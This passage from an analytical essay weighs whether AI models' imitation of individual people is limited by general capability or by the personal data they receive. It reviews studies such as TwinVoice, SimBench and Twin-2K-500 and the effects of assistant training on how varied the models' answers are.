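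In their other tests, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 effects that people showed in experiments on judgement, such as the sunk-cost effect, while the other five models reproduced between five and seven. But it was slightly less accurate about individuals than two older DeepSeek models. Apparently, a model can get better at reproducing common human errors without getting better at predicting which people will make them.

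Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, trained a model called Chiron to predict people's answers from their questionnaires and writing. Its accuracy averaged 50.4% over 29 areas, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for the frontier models. Specialised training therefore made a larger difference (at least 8.6 points) than the choice of frontier model (at most 2.5 points).

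Chiron had an advantage because it had trained on other people's answers in 25 of the 29 areas. This kind of training doesn't always help on topics outside the training data. Ahn and colleagues tested a model fine-tuned on 170 social science experiments. It scored 7.57% on new predictions about those experiments but only 0.73% on 40 other experiments, where an ordinary GPT-4o-mini scored 1.77%. However, Ye, Huo and colleagues report that Chiron's advantage extends to areas it hadn't trained on.

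### Recognising a reply and writing one

TwinVoice gives the clearest evidence that more capable models imitate a person better. The model gets 15 to 30 items from someone's past and picks that person's real reply from four options. It also writes its own reply. GPT-5 chooses between that reply and the three wrong options, and rates its similarity to the real reply from 1 to 5.

| Model | Public posts | Telegram chats | Characters in novels | Own reply chosen by judge | Similarity |
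|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.9% | 41.2% | 66.3% | 37.4% | 2.03 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.6% | 70.0% | 81.0% | 45.1% | 2.06 |
| GPT-5 | 46.9% | 77.4% | 89.4% | 48.5% | 2.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9% | 84.4% | 90.2% | 47.9% | 2.12 |

The last two columns are averages over all three kinds of material. Guessing would score 25% on everything except similarity.

The large gains in the middle columns are weaker evidence of better imitation than they appear. The novels come from Project Gutenberg, so the models were probably trained on them. Du and colleagues say in one place that the wrong options for the chats are real messages and in another that GPT-5 generated them. If GPT-5 did, a good model might pick the right option just because it sounds less like a machine. The public posts are the best test, because their wrong options are other users' real replies. Accuracy on them rose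 by 19 points from GPT-3.5 to Claude Sonnet 4. But the published comparison doesn't test the models without the person's history, so some of that gain may come from getting better at judging which reply fits the post.

Models improved much less at writing the reply themselves. Similarity rose by only 0.1 on a five-point scale between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5. The test's design may partly explain this, since a person could plausibly have written many different replies and the judge compares the model's reply with only one of them. But an agent that answers Nora's messages has to write the replies without four options to choose from.

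Du and colleagues also broke the results down by the six capabilities described earlier. Models did best on vocabulary and consistent opinions and worst on tone and memory. They ranked in much the same order on all six, so stronger models seem to improve on every capability. On 50 of the public posts, GPT-5 picked the right reply 30 times and a majority vote of three human annotators did so 33 times, but this comparison is too small to show much. The annotators were strangers working from the same history, so friends might have done better.

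### Imitating anyone, or a group

In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, a model only had to pass as human, not as a specific person. According to Wellyanto and colleagues, judges in these tests took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7% of games with its best prompt, and GPT-4.5 in 73% when it had a persona. These figures aren't directly comparable because the tests had different formats. In the GPT-4 test, each judge talked to one partner, and real people passed 66% of the time, 16 points above GPT-4. In the GPT-4.5 test, the judge chose between a model and a person, as in the Personal Imitation Game, so the 73% means that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real person.

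That is clear progress, but the prompt also mattered a great deal. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), GPT-4.5 failed the test without its persona.

Simulating a group is closer to imitating a person, because the model has to know what real people answer. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, tested 45 models on 20 datasets, from opinion surveys to moral dilemmas. The model predicts what share of a group chose each option. Its score is

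$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{TVD}(P,Q)}{\text{TVD}(P,U)}\right)$$

where $P$ is the real distribution of answers, $Q$ is the model's prediction and $U$ is an even split. TVD, the total variation distance, is the share of answers that would have to change to turn one distribution into the other. If 70% of people say yes and the model predicts 60%, the distance is 0.1. An even split is 0.2 away, so the model scores 50. (The published scores use an average over each dataset in the denominator.)

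The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models did worse than an even split. Within a model family, scores rose roughly with the logarithm of model size, so each equal gain takes several times as many parameters. Across eight models, scores correlated at 0.94 with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, but only at 0.48 with AIME mathematics. Eight models are too few to draw much from that difference, though the correlation with MMLU-Pro is strong enough to take seriously. Extra reasoning made little difference, raising o4-mini's score by 1.2 points and lowering Claude 3.7 Sonnet's by 1.3.

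Models did worse when the group was narrower, and an individual is the narrowest group. Specifying people's gender lowered the score by 1.2 points on average, and specifying how religious they were lowered it by 9.9. These drops are larger than they would be on typical questions, because Hu and colleagues picked questions on which groups differ a lot.

*SimBench* compares finished products that differ in many ways besides size. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, had better control. They took 85 small models with the same design and training text, and varied only the amount of computation used in training, $C$. The models' prediction error $L$ closely followed

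$$\log L \approx \beta \log C + \alpha$$

with a negative $\beta$, so more computation meant less error. This relation explained 97% of the variation on psychology experiments, 88% on a long-running American survey and 85% on a survey of values around the world. They then used 35 larger models, with up to 70 billion parameters, to estimate what lower error would mean for accuracy.

Whether more capable models imitated people better depended on the task. Most opinions and behaviour should become much easier to predict, especially for groups that write a lot of English online. Predictions on the American survey improved more slowly. That task is the most like building a twin, because the model gets one person's answers from 1986 to 2011 and has to predict that person's answer in 2019. Models didn't get better at imitating some human quirks, such as aversion to risk, as they got larger, and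 fine-tuning models of up to 8 billion parameters didn't change that.

### What assistant training does

Ziems and colleagues used models without assistant training, the training on instructions and human preferences that all of today's commercial models have had. Assistant training could make models worse at imitation, since a model that has learned to give one good answer may be less able to give the different answers that different people would.

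Hu and colleagues measured this on 13 pairs of models, with one model in each pair given the training and the other not. The effect depended on how much people disagreed, on a scale from 0 (everyone gives the same answer) to 1 (answers are evenly spread). Where people mostly agreed, training improved the score by up to 40 points. The benefit shrank steadily as disagreement rose, and above about 0.8 the trained models did worse. They also split the overall effect into a gain of 6.5 points, probably from following instructions better, and a loss of 1.7 points from less varied answers.

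However, the two models in each pair gave their answers differently. The trained models stated a percentage for each option, while the researchers read the untrained models' probabilities directly. Trained models do worse when researchers read their probabilities directly too. Since a twin usually gives an answer, not a set of percentages, 1.7 points may understate the loss.

Assistant training may also explain why models imitate unpleasant or unusual people so poorly. On questionnaires about manipulativeness and belief in conspiracies, even the best models often did worse than predicting an even split of answers. A model imitating someone who thinks the moon landings were faked might give more reasonable answers than that person would.

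The twins' answers are narrow in the same way. Ahn and colleagues found that in three datasets, the spread of the twins' answers was typically 49% to 63% of the human spread. In the fourth, it was 99%. That dataset used GPT-3, which dates from before assistant training became standard. This fits the theory, but the GPT-3 data covers only four political questions, so it is weak evidence.

Twins can vary about as much as real people do without imitating each person better. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on people's earlier answers raised the variation between twins from 63% to 93% of the human level, but the fine-tuned twins captured less than half as much of what was distinctive about each person's answers to particular questions.

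There is less evidence about manner. TwinVoice's low scores for tone are consistent with models keeping some of their assistant voice when they imitate someone, but none of these studies compares a model's tone before and after assistant training. The idea that this voice gets harder to suppress is still a guess.

### The case for capability

Someone who thinks general capability is the bottleneck can point out that the evidence against this view comes from old models. The newest model that Peng and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Pro, scores about 21 points below Claude Fable 5.2 on the ECI. That gap is nearly as large as the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro.

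Using personal data well is also a skill, and perhaps a hard one. The model has to read hundreds of answers, work out what kind of person would give them, and predict how that person would answer a question about something else. Frontier models were poor at learning from their own notes in Epoch AI's board-game test in July 2026 and clearly better by October. Models could similarly get better at using personal data to imitate someone.

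Current models don't use all the information they are given. Ahn and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a simple statistical formula, to the same records the twins were given. It predicted individual differences about twice as well as the twins in the 19 studies (9.0% against 4.4%) and almost three times as well in Twin-2K-500 (15.4% against 5.3%). The regression could learn from other participants' answers to the same question, which the twins were not given. But a model trained on enough text about people might already have learned much of what the regression had to learn from those answers.

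### The case for personal data

The opposing view is that nobody can work out facts about Nora that her data doesn't contain, however clever they are. Suppose $S_{\text{model}}$ is the share of individual differences that a twin predicts, $S_{\text{data}}$ is the share that an ideal reader of the same data would predict, and $S_{\text{stable}}$ is the share that stays the same when people answer again. Then

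$$S_{\text{model}} \le S_{\text{data}} \le S_{\text{stable}}$$

A better model can raise only the first of these. Raising the second takes better data. Ahn and colleagues' figures for Twin-2K-500 show how much room there might be:

| Source of the prediction | Share of individual differences |
|---|---|
| Twin | 5.3% |
| Regression on the same records | 15.4% |
| The person's own earlier answer to the same question | about 37% |
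| Stable part, the most any predictor could reach | 61.2% |

Of the 61.2 stable points, only 6.4 come from a general tendency to give high or low answers. The other 54.8 come from how a person answers particular questions, and the twins captured about a tenth of that.

The twins did much better where the data was relevant. On ten questions about the person's support for policies, they captured 13.4 points of this question-specific part, compared with 0.4 points on the other questions, although people's answers were about equally stable on both. More data of the same kind may also add little. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) describes twins that predict how people will rate a message. Across models, these twins were about as accurate with only one to seven earlier ratings as with more.

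The regression shows that an ideal reader of the data could predict at least 15.4%, but the true limit could be 20% or 50%. The whole gap between 15.4% and 61.2% therefore can't be attributed to either missing information or a failure to use it, and Ahn and colleagues say their results can't separate the two.

### Where each view holds

The two views are mostly about different parts of imitation, so both can be right:

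| Part of imitation | Main limit at present | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the person's tasks | Capability | Scores on paid work have risen quickly |
| Guessing what similar people would say | Capability | Scores rise with model size in *SimBench* |
| Recognising the person's reply | Capability, at least in part | A 19-point rise on TwinVoice's public posts |
| Writing the reply | Unclear | Similarity has barely moved |
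| Answering new questions as the person would | Probably data, with some room for capability | Changing the model has helped little so far |
| Shared memories | Data | A model can't recall what nobody recorded |
| Making the person's mistakes | Both, and perhaps assistant training | Larger models came no closer to human risk aversion |

The capability view is strongest on tasks that a competent stranger could do after a briefing, such as handling Nora's bookings or guessing what a history teacher would think about exams, while the data view is strongest on what only her friends would get right.

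Existing data could test the disputed row. A researcher could run the latest frontier models on Peng and colleagues' 19 studies, with and without personal data, and average several answers from each twin. If the score with full data rose from 4.4% to 9% or more while the score without it stayed near zero, that would be strong evidence against the view that data is the bottleneck. If the score with full data stayed near 4% through several more generations, and an old model improved when given more relevant data, that would be strong evidence against the capability view. The sample is large enough to detect a one-point change.

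However, a newer model may have been trained on the questions and the participants' answers, since both have been public since 2025. The safest test would ask the same people new questions, but only Peng's team can do that because the identifiers needed to contact the participants are private.
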